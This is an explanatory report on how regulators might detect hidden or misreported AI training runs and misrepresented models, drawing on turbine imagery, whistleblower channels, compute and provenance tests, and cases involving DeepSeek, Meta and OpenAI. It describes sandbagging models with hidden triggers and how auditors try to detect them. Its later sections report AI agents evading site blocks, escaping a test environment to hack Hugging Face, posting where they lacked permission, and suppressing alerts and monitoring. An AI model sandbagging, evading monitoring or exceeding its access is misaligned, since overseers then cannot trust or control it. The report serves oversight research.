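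By then the dispute was over whether the turbines legally needed permits. Officials cited an exemption that they said let turbines run for up to 364 days without one. A lawyer for the centre told reporters that no such exemption existed for turbines and that the 364 days had passed anyway (Fortune, 2025). Willison (2025) quotes a webinar speaker who used the same exemption to defend all 35 turbines, which suggests that xAI's defenders no longer disputed the count.

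The county approved a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025, and xAI removed the rest. People disagree about why:

- The Southern Environmental Law Center links the removal to its threat to sue.
- The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities* has xAI acting only once it had the permit.
- In the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months*, the reason is that a new substation had begun to supply 150 MW.

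An ordinary photograph showed how many turbines there were, and the thermal one showed that most were running. But xAI had never hidden the site, so the images showed only that a statement about a known place was false. For an AI regulator, that is closer to catching a misreported run than to finding a hidden one. The images also didn't show what the chips were computing.

A later case across the state line, in Southaven, Mississippi, was a little more like a search. In November 2025 people there began complaining about noise, which the Southern Environmental Law Center calls the first public sign that unpermitted turbines were running in Southaven for xAI's second data centre. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* later reported on thermal drone footage of the plant. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026. On 30 October a federal judge refused to dismiss the case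 and rejected xAI's argument that its turbines counted as mobile equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

xAI needed turbines because it wanted far more power than the grid could supply. The original 8 MW would have run about 5,300 H100s, enough to pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 54 days. A firm that wanted only to cross that threshold would have needed no turbines, so neighbours would have heard no turbine noise.

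### People who know

The best source on a small site may be somebody who worked on it. Scher and Thiergart rate spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews as highly feasible ways to find secret AI development, and think an authority could have these methods in place within a year.

A large run involves a lot of people. Meta's paper on the Llama 3 models lists several hundred contributors, though it covers a family of models and many of those people probably didn't work on the largest run. Chip resellers, electricians, cooling engineers and power company staff know about the building but not the model. At a firm like Corvane, I would guess a few dozen people know something and perhaps ten know most of it.

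Few of the people involved know that anything is wrong. An electrician sees 7,000 chips but doesn't know what they compute. An engineer on the training team knows the token count but may assume that the lawyers have notified the Commission. Once the model is released, the engineer can check that assumption against the Commission's public list of systemic-risk models.

Insiders can also supply evidence that no instrument can. If Corvane called its undeclared run research, an employee might have seen the launch plan that disproves it. An employee would also know whether a "new version" started from the old model's weights, or whether a manager told the team to log training as inference. Even a tip without documents helps the Office decide what to ask for under Article 91, and a firm finds it harder to answer vaguely when the request is for one particular log.

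#### Protection in the EU and California

The AI Office opened its whistleblower channel at the end of November 2025. Anyone with a professional connection to a model provider can use it, including employees, contractors, shareholders and managers (Pingen, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, 2026). They can stay anonymous and write in any official EU language. A secure inbox lets the Office ask follow-up questions without learning who is answering (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026).

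Outsiders have fewer options. The Office's general complaints tool isn't anonymous and doesn't cover model providers' obligations. A separate channel serves companies that build products on someone else's model. Neither is meant for a neighbour or satellite analyst who suspects an undeclared model, though they could still write to the Office.

Legal protection came later than the tool. At the launch, Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* warned that people who reported before August 2026 would be exposed to retaliation. Since 2 August 2026, under Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's general whistleblower law, Directive 2019/1937, has covered breaches of the Act. Digital Magazin's *Whistleblower & KI-Sicherheit*, a German guide to the change, lists former employees, job applicants and suppliers among those protected. The directive forbids retaliation, and an employer who dismisses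 a whistleblower has to prove that the dismissal was unrelated to the report. It doesn't protect someone who hacks into a system to get evidence.

Under Article 21 of the directive, people also aren't liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the report was necessary to reveal a breach. That helps an engineer in Paris more than one in Texas, who could use the same inbox but would probably depend on American law if the firm fired them.

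California's SB 53 protects a narrower group, employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their contracts can't forbid them from reporting a breach of SB 53's transparency rules, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. A technician who runs the cluster wouldn't normally qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report illegal conduct, but keeping a training run secret may not breach SB 53.

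#### Why insiders may stay silent

Anonymity protects whistleblowers least when few people know the full story of a run, which is also when the regulator most needs their reports. If only ten people know it, the details in a report can reveal who wrote it, however secure the inbox. A firm can keep that number small by telling each team only what it needs to know, and a run at the EU threshold needs far fewer people than a frontier run.

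A ban on retaliation also doesn't fully cover what people could lose by reporting a site. Shares in a private AI company may be worth more than years of salary, and a large fine on the company could reduce their value. An engineer who wins a case for unfair dismissal may still struggle to find another job in a small industry.

The AI Office keeps the reports confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has used the channel to reveal an undeclared run. The Office also has to allow for reports that are mistaken or motivated by a grudge. An employee who saw 7,000 chips in use may have seen a legal inference service, and the Office would need invoices, logs or the model itself before it could act.

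## What testing the released model can reveal

A firm earns most from a model by selling access to it, which lets customers, rivals and regulators examine the model. Even if nobody found Corvane's chips and none of its engineers talked, Corvane would have to offer the finished model to the public to recover what it spent. If this reasoning holds, a run is easiest to hide when the firm keeps the model in-house. The strength of the reasoning depends on how much an auditor can work out from a model's answers.

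### Estimating compute from performance

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict how much a model's performance improves with more compute, data and parameters. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes them as the basis of compute thresholds. An auditor could apply them in reverse by testing a model, finding models with known training compute that score about the same, and inferring that the new model used a similar amount.

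Denain, in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, an analysis for Epoch AI, measured how steep the relationship is. Above 10^24 FLOP, accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, rises by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems, it rises by about 17 points, with much more scatter. An auditor can use these slopes to work out how far a model's score should exceed what its declared compute predicts:

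| True compute | Declared compute | Expected gap on GPQA Diamond | Expected gap on MATH Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 0.9 × 10^25 | 1.5 points | 2 points |
| 1.8 × 10^25 | 0.9 × 10^25 | 4 points | 5 points |
| 5 × 10^26 | 0.9 × 10^25 | 21 points | 30 points |

No auditor could detect Corvane's 1.5-point gap. Small differences in score also produce large errors in estimated compute. If an honestly reported model happens to score six points above the GPQA Diamond trend, the auditor's compute estimate will be about three times too high.

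A firm that reported its compute honestly could still produce a gap like the 21-point one in the last row. Denain found that recent models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 outperform older ones on both tests, so an auditor who compares a 2026 model with models from 2023 will overestimate its compute. Post-training can have the same effect on a narrow skill. Pistillo and Villalobos cite Minerva, which was fine-tuned on mathematics using less than a tenth of the original training compute. An auditor who judged Minerva by its mathematics score would greatly overestimate its training compute.

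Reasoning at run time causes the largest error. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than usual can reduce the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. On Denain's slope, a hundredfold increase in training compute corresponds to 24 points on GPQA Diamond, more than the gap from the largest false declaration in the table. An evaluator could limit this error by capping how long the model may reason, if the firm's service allows it.

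All these effects make a model look as if it took more compute to train than it did, so a high score isn't proof of under-reporting, but it does give the AI Office a reason to ask for training logs.

An auditor also needs a common measure of ability, because developers rarely publish results on the same tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Epoch AI, 2025) describes a way to place scores from many benchmarks on one scale. The method doesn't assume any relationship between ability and training compute, which would make the auditor's reasoning circular.

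#### How wide outside estimates are

The reference models add further error, because outsiders have had to estimate the compute of many of them. When Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025, DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models that had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. If a firm discloses too little, Epoch AI publishes a 90% confidence interval instead of a single figure.

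Part of the estimate's wide range comes from utilisation. In one analysis, Epoch AI assumes 15% to 35% for pre-training but only 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model learns from scores on its own answers. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its methods, gives 30% to 50% as typical for large runs.

Using the lower range for pre-training, even an outsider who knew exactly how many chips Corvane used, and for how many days, would estimate the run at no more than 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the true figure. A real outsider wouldn't know either number, so their estimate would be less certain.

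### Distillation

Distillation makes performance a less reliable guide to training compute than the other methods do, because a small model that learns from a large model's answers needs much less compute to train. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar ways of reusing a model reduce training compute by up to about a factor of ten. They estimate that model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues to train it, saves 20% to 76% of training compute.

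Suppose Corvane keeps its 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP model as an internal teacher, trains a student on the teacher's answers with 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP in total, and sells only the student. If distillation gives the full tenfold saving, the student performs about as well as the teacher. Since the teacher's training doesn't count towards the student's total, a file that lists 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP for the student would be true.

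An auditor who estimated the student's compute from its scores would get about 1.2 × 10^25 and suspect a false declaration. The student's declaration would be accurate, but the suspicion could lead the auditor to ask what the student had learned from. This is one of the few ways in which a released model can provide evidence of an unreleased one. The evidence is ambiguous because the teacher could be another firm's model, in which case Corvane would have no hidden run.

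Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators allow for a saving of up to ten times when they calculate the compute of reused models. That would put the student at the threshold or slightly above it. But ten is the top of the range, so a regulator that applied it to every student would also catch developers who had saved far less. Pistillo and Villalobos also concede that the underlying experiments weren't designed to measure savings.

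### Testing whether a model is really an update

If a firm sells a new model as a version of an old one, researchers can test that claim without knowing how much compute the training used. Models that share ancestry tend to give the same answers, including the same odd ones. The simplest test, in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), checks whether two models produce the same next token significantly more often than unrelated models of a similar kind do.

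Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, made the test more selective. Their method borrows its name from the study of manuscripts, in which scholars work out which copy came from which by the variants they share. It works like this:

1. Put 3,000 multiple-choice questions to the older model, with the answer options in several different orders.
2. Keep questions that the model gets wrong confidently, and in the same way whatever the order.
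3. Discard those on which an unrelated model often makes the same mistake.
4. Put the best 40 to the suspect model and count how often it repeats the mistakes.

Stemma was tested on 770 pairs of models, of which 98 were related. With a cut-off that wrongly linked 1% of unrelated pairs, it found 87.8% of the related ones, while none of four rival methods found more than 19.4%. Part of the gap came from how the models were prompted. When both models in a pair received plain text without chat formatting, the best rival found 81.6% and Stemma 89.8%.

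Zhang and colleagues set out to prove that two models are related, but if the AI Office suspected a false update, it would want to show that Corvane's "version" of its 2024 model is unrelated to the original. At the same cut-off, the test would identify about 99% of unrelated models but wrongly label about 12% of genuine updates as new. The Office could lower the cut-off so that it wrongly flags fewer honest firms, but it would then miss more false updates.

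A match wouldn't be conclusive either. The question for the Commission is whether the firm did a new large pre-training run. The related pairs included distilled models, so the test might classify a model as a descendant even if the firm trained it from scratch on its predecessor's answers.

The test also has less evidence behind it for large models. The largest in the sample had 14 billion parameters, compared with 200 billion for Corvane's. The researchers assumed that nobody had altered the suspect model to avoid the test, and they say Stemma should not be the sole basis for enforcement.

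Building the list of questions requires the older model's internal scores for each answer, so the Office would need Corvane's cooperation or a formal request. If the Office obtained the weights of both models, it could compare them directly. Stemma is more useful when a firm claims to have modified someone else's openly released model to benefit from the one-third rule, because anyone can download the original and check the claim without the firm's help.

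A test that uses the training record could be harder to fool. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the tendency of language models to remember recent training text better than earlier text. If a model descends from a particular run, it should remember text from late in that run better than text from early in it. The AI Office could ask for the order in which Corvane trained its 2024 model on its data and look for this pattern in the alleged update. The test probably wouldn't reveal that a firm had cut the early part of a run from its records to understate the number of training tokens, since the remaining text would still be in the right order.

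A modified model could also be classified as new when its behaviour changes enough. A companion to the study by Erben and colleagues, in the same European collection, covers this approach. Using behaviour would avoid the argument over ancestry, but the grace period for older models depends on ancestry.

### Testing which model a service runs

A regulator may also need to know whether the model it examined is the one customers get. Most research on this concerns ordinary fraud, in which a company charges for an expensive model and answers some requests with a cheap one. *KBF* (2026) attributes this fraud to the price gap between flagship and budget models and cites studies that found deceptive claims among unofficial resellers.

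The AI Office could use the same tests against a developer, because it can demand the weights of the declared model and compare them with the public service. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes such a test. The auditor sends 200 ordinary requests and uses the weights to calculate how surprising each reply would be if the declared model had written it. Honest companies run models with different settings, which shifts the scores of all the replies together, so the method corrects for any common shift before counting the replies that still look out of place.

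The test wrongly flagged at most 6.9% of audits on any of 26 honest services. Its success in catching a service that answered one request in ten with a different model depended heavily on the substitute. These are the results when the service claimed to run Qwen3.8-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba:

| Substitute | Caught, short replies with fixed settings | Caught, longer replies with default settings |
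|---|---|---|
| Previous release, from another company's service | 33% | 69% |
| Previous release, from the developer's own service | 42% | 0% |
| Sibling that uses a mixture of experts | 73% | 100% |
| Smaller sibling | 83% | 99% |
| A DeepSeek model | 100% | 100% |

The two weakest rows matter most for mislabelling, because a firm that passes off a new model as an old one will usually swap closely related models in the same family. The firm would presumably swap every request instead of a tenth of them, but that might not make the swap easier to detect, since the method discounts any change that affects all the replies alike. Even at one request in four, the highest rate in the experiment, the test flagged the developer's own service only 7% of the time with default settings.

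A service that recognises an auditor's questions could send them to the model it advertises, so *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) requires questions that look like normal traffic. In the API-TAIL experiments, an adapted version of the paper's test caught none of the services that used a different model for a tenth of their replies.

Auditors can also check a model without its weights if they have a record of its earlier answers. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared services' answers to 500 chosen questions with answers collected earlier, and correctly identified 13 of 14 models. When a firm notifies the AI Office of a model, the Office could save the model's answers and repeat the questions months later. A mismatch would show that the service had changed, though the cause might be an update or different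 software.

### Finding abilities that a firm has played down

Making a model look weak can help a firm persuade the Commission that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, or avoid classification for a model below it. The crudest way is to report poor results from a careless test. The firm could also train the model to do badly when it detects a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

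An evaluator who can only send questions learns a lower bound on the model's abilities. A refusal may be scored the same as a wrong answer, so evaluators ask for a version that doesn't refuse and has no filter in front of it. They may also ask for the model's weights or for permission to fine-tune it. In the EU, the Commission can demand this access, but elsewhere evaluators mostly depend on the firm's consent.

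#### A blind test

The most realistic experiment came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, with the research group FAR.AI and the developer Anthropic. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) split into two teams. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to perform like a weaker model on some tests unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. The other three were not trained to underperform, though some behaved oddly in ways that might look suspicious. The second team had to find the underperformers without knowing how any of the models had been trained.

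The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading answers, rewording questions and examining the models' internal activity, but classified only one of the five models correctly. They gave each honest model at least a 90% chance of underperforming, and named one of the two underperformers as the only model they would confidently deploy.

They then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They found the underperformer they had missed and cleared one honest model, but became unsure about the other underperformer. That left them with two correct out of five, slightly worse than guessing would do on average. They ran out of time, and the researchers' later analysis suggests that training every model on every test would have caught both underperformers.

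Fine-tuning the underperforming models on a single correct answer from a test restored their full ability on that test. Honest models sometimes improved too, so an improvement didn't prove deception. Training on a different kind of task didn't help, so an evaluator needs a correct example of the ability being tested. For a dangerous skill, that example may be hard to obtain or unsafe to write.

Taylor and colleagues had too few models to calculate a general detection rate. They also warn that models with a built-in trigger may be easier to restore than ones that underperform for other reasons.

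To decide whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class, the AI Office needs to know what the model can do. The model's score after fine-tuning is good evidence of that, whether or not the firm cheated, so restoring the model's ability may be enough for this decision. The Office needs proof of deliberate underperformance only if it wants to fine the firm for misleading it.

#### Other ways to detect it

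Fine-tuning on correct examples is the most widely used way to recover hidden ability, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, got similar results without training. They compared a model's internal activity when it answered honestly and when it underperformed, then set a few internal values to their levels during honest answers. Across eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered between 94% and 101% of the lost performance.

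But the method needs examples of honest answering, and in the main experiments the researchers got them by supplying the trigger. A firm that had built in a trigger wouldn't tell the AI Office what it was. The method also failed on models whose developers had used a different technique, which diverts the model's internal activity each time it runs.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried using statistical methods from human exams instead of internal access. A student who fails easy questions but passes hard ones looks suspicious, even if the total mark is normal. The researchers gave models a safety test and told some to be as cautious as possible, either on every question or only on some. Checking for odd patterns of answers caught 90% to 97% of the models that changed their behaviour on some questions, but only 35% of those that changed it on every question. Comparing each model with its own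 earlier results caught 84% of this second group, and the two checks together caught 94% to 97% of all cases.

These figures make the method look better than it is. The cut-off for odd patterns flagged 10% of ordinary models, and a regulator testing a new model has no earlier results to compare it with. The models were also instructed to hide unsafe behaviour, rather than trained to hide a skill. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they haven't shown that the method works on models trained to evade it.

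Simpler ideas have done worse. Psychologists who suspect a patient of faking memory loss look for scores below chance, because someone who always avoids the right answer must know it. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this check on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that were told to underperform. Their scores didn't fall below chance, because they favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers. Asking a model whether it underperformed isn't reliable either. In *Did you lie?* (2026), two ordinary Llama models wrongly admitted to underperforming on 3 and 6 of 11 questions, although three other models did not.

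### Comparing sales claims with filings

Buyers compare models by their benchmark scores, and investors want evidence that a costly run produced a better model than rivals have. A firm that tells the Commission its model is weak must therefore either give up sales or publicly contradict what it told the Commission. The Commission can check for such a contradiction without special access.

Suppose Corvane notified the Commission truthfully but argued that its model was too weak to pose a systemic risk, citing a score of 45% on a science test. If its launch announcement gave 70% on the same test, the AI Office could ask for the settings behind both results. Corvane might have an honest explanation. Firms tend to advertise their best result, perhaps one achieved with long reasoning, web search or several attempts per question. The Office would then have to decide which settings reflect what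 the model can do. If Corvane instead said it had exaggerated the advertised score, it would be admitting that it had misled its customers.

This comparison works better for ability than for compute. Developers advertise scores but seldom publish enough training details to calculate total compute. They may not want to overstate compute either, because a firm can impress investors by claiming to have trained a strong model with little of it. A firm may therefore have reason to understate compute both in public and in its declaration, so a match between the two figures doesn't show that either is true.

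### Models that stay inside the firm

None of these tests works on a model that the firm never releases. An auditor can't question it, and it has no advertised scores to check. Lineage and identity tests compare the released model with something from the hidden one, such as its weights, its past answers or the order of its training data, and the AI Office can't ask for any of these unless it knows that the hidden model exists.

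The argument that a run must eventually show up in a product also assumes that selling a model is the main way to profit from it. A developer can use its strongest model to write code, run experiments and generate training data for a successor, then sell only the successor. If the successor learned from the hidden model's answers, it may perform suspiciously well for its declared compute. If the hidden model only wrote the software that trained it, the successor's answers may contain no trace of the earlier run.

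## What AI companies have been caught or accused of doing

By late November 2026, no regulator or court had publicly found that an AI company had under-reported training compute or hidden a run it had to report. The closest cases involve other conduct, such as publishing a narrowly defined cost figure or telling a government too late.

The clean record is weak evidence of compliance, because regulators have barely begun to look. Stegmüller reported in *Hugging-Face-Hack* in mid-October that the European Commission had found no infringement of the AI Act over the summer's AI hacking incidents and had imposed no sanction. One point in dispute was whether the Act covers tests that a firm runs before putting a model on the market. If it doesn't, unreleased models could also fall outside the Act.

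A month later, the Commission was still gathering information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists its latest questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, which covered the number of incidents, the effects in the EU, changes to the firms' safety practices, and reports that new models are harder to monitor. None of the questions concerned training compute. The same newsletter summarises an open letter in which three policy organisations urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about compute, because the heaviest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

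### What DeepSeek left out of its training cost

DeepSeek's case comes closest to a dispute over a compute figure. In its December 2024 technical report, DeepSeek stated that training its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Many commentators took this for the whole cost of building a frontier model, and on one day in January 2025 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value.

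DeepSeek had stated in the report that the sum covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation and had spent more than $500 million on chips. Both dollar figures could be right, since the first is the cost of a single run and the second is the company's total spending on chips.

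Outsiders can rarely see how much of an AI company's spending on research computing goes to final training runs. When Epoch AI compared the two amounts, it took the totals for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, from documents they filed before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. It still had only three companies to compare, too few to determine what drives the ratio.

DeepSeek published enough for a concordance check of its compute. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

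6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The chip-hours DeepSeek declared for V3 allow at most 9.9 × 10^24 operations at 16-bit precision, because an H800 has the same 16-bit peak speed as an H100. The implied utilisation is 33%, well inside the normal range. All the inputs come from DeepSeek, but the true number of operations would have to be three times the declared one for V3 to cross the EU threshold.

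The Commission also allows the exclusion that annoyed critics, as long as the excluded experiments yielded only lessons. Several laws and proposals now depend on counts of cost and compute, so *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) sets out seven principles for them.

#### Which chips it used

The argument over DeepSeek's chips was mainly about American export controls. Nvidia designed the H800 for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips, and the United States banned its export to China in October 2023. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, claimed in January 2025 that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s that it couldn't talk about. In June an unnamed senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained large volumes of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get round the controls. The official offered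 no public proof, and Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

DeepSeek disclosed a little more in September 2025, in a *Nature* paper on R1, the reasoning model it built from V3. It put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, on 512 H800s, and acknowledged that it owned A100s, an older chip, and had used them in preparatory work. By these figures, post-training was about 5% of the combined cost of V3 and R1. Erben and colleagues had estimated roughly 20%. Either their estimate was too high or DeepSeek's figure again leaves out some costs.

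Using H100s instead of H800s would hardly change the number of operations. An auditor would care more about how many chips DeepSeek had, because undisclosed chips raise the upper limit on what it could have trained.

### The Llama 4 model that Meta didn't release

In April 2025 Meta announced its Llama 4 Maverick model with a score of 1,417 on LMArena, a leaderboard on which people vote between two anonymous answers. The score put Meta in second place, but Meta had submitted a version tuned for conversation, not the model that anyone could download. Its announcement did mention an "experimental chat version", which few readers would have taken to mean a separate model.

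Developers soon noticed that the two versions gave different kinds of answers. LMArena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to please voters. They published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could judge the answers, and tightened their rules. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when they tested it.

Meta replied that it experimented with many custom versions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led its generative AI work, denied a separate rumour that it had trained on test questions. Yann LeCun, until recently Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before the release. LMArena disputed the paper's conclusions.

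Meta wanted its model to look strong. A firm arguing that its model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class would want it to look weak, and could make the same kind of substitution by sending the Commission results from a weaker version than the one it sells. People caught Meta because they could download the released model and compare. With a closed model, they would have had to rely on tests such as API-TAIL, which do not reliably distinguish closely related models.

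### OpenAI and its own safety rules

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. It also bars them from making misleading statements about compliance (Fortune, 2026). Each developer writes its own framework, so a dispute can depend on what the developer meant by it.

The first prominent dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. In the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI said this was the first launch it was treating as "High" capability in cybersecurity. The company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but activated the associated safeguards.

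The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards in its own Preparedness Framework. The framework calls for special measures to guard against a high-risk model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and Midas saw no sign of them before the release. OpenAI argued that these measures are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for a long time. It conceded to Fortune that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card.

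OpenAI did add safeguards. Its guide *Cyber Safety* describes training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and sending suspicious traffic to a less capable model. Those measures protect against customers misusing the model, but Midas was asking about the model misbehaving by itself. The case therefore depends on whether the autonomy condition was already in the framework or OpenAI added it when it needed it. No court or regulator had publicly ruled on that by late November.

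In September, Midas made a simpler accusation, that OpenAI had released models without the risk tiers it had promised. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May to comply with the law, said each new model would get a tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra were then released without tiers in any category. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied and pointed to evaluations under its Preparedness Framework. Midas says those evaluations leave out loss of control.

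This claim needs far less interpretation than the earlier one because anyone can see whether a system card contains a risk tier. Both claims concern what a firm owes once it has declared a model, not training compute, so they are closer to misreporting than to hiding.

### Telling the authorities late

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got round blocks on a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health scheme. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the agent reached public and non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

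OpenAI discovered the access during a review in August and emailed the agency's public mailbox on 10 September. Officials checked that mailbox once a day, and the agency took another five days to inform the Australian Cyber Security Centre. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the delay "way too long" and said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had admitted that its protocols were not good enough.

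TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* treats the delay between discovery and disclosure as the most significant one. That delay is the easiest to blame on OpenAI, which admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. But if OpenAI discovered the access in mid-August, as TechRadar says in one passage (another says July), about 58 of the 84 days had passed by then, and a stricter notification deadline would have saved at most the remaining 26. In that case, the longer delay came before discovery, while OpenAI didn't know what its own agents had done.

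Firms may not know everything about their own training either. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California's attorney general said OpenAI had found in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Someone auditing compute from a firm's logs would want to know which people or agents could edit them.

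#### What Brussels knew, and when

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

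The Commission's account differs. On 23 July its spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that it had received a notification from OpenAI, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. Officials later said that both OpenAI and Anthropic, which had disclosed hacking incidents of its own, had informed them before the incidents became public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The officials were better placed than Benifei to know what the Commission had received, but they gave no date, so the companies could have informed them as little as an hour beforehand.

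In a German case, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a collaborative site for software developers, to leave each other results and hints between 11 May and 2 July. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* reports that the agents had permission to read the site but not to post on it.

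Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report about the wiki but would not say when, so outsiders can't tell whether it did so before the researchers published. Providers of systemic-risk models have to report serious incidents "without undue delay". That deadline is more open to dispute than the two-week limit for notifying the Commission of a model above the compute threshold.

#### OpenAI's answers to California

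California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models. He also accuses the company of stonewalling his investigation (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

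California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*). The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but hasn't answered detailed questions about those incidents. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had published a technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the state's allegations.

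If the state is right, an investigator with a subpoena can know that 80 incidents happened and, months later, still be unable to examine them. The AI Office would face a similar problem if Corvane answered an Article 91 request with press releases.

### Fewer published compute figures

AI developers used to disclose training compute more freely. In 2020 OpenAI reported that training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, it withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety.

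The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a study led by Stanford researchers, scores developers on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers had revised the questions and added companies. Developers were most secretive about their training data and training compute. Scores in 2025 ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and the image company Midjourney, so secrecy is at least partly a choice.

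AI companies often fail to publish information about training even where the law requires it. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by the Dublin research group AIAL, counted 20 missing summaries of training data when the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. AIAL also found gaps in the 39 published summaries, none of which mentioned any of the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training.

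A developer that publishes no compute figure avoids making a false claim about compute, and it leaves rivals and researchers with no figure to check for consistency, whereas they could check V3's.

### Who found the cases

| Case | Type | Who brought it to light | Outcome by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's $5.6 million | Narrow definition, openly stated | Outside analysts | No finding against DeepSeek |
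| GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards | Narrow reading of its own rules | Midas Project | No public ruling |
| Llama 4 on LMArena | Wrong version shown | Developers and LMArena | LMArena tightened its rules |
| Medicare portal | Delay | OpenAI's own review | OpenAI admitted waiting too long; Australia is investigating |
| German wiki | Possible delay | Four outside researchers | The Commission is examining OpenAI's report |
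| OpenAI's missing risk tiers | Silence | Midas Project | No public ruling |
| Missing training-data summaries | Silence | AIAL | Formal requests to more than 30 companies |

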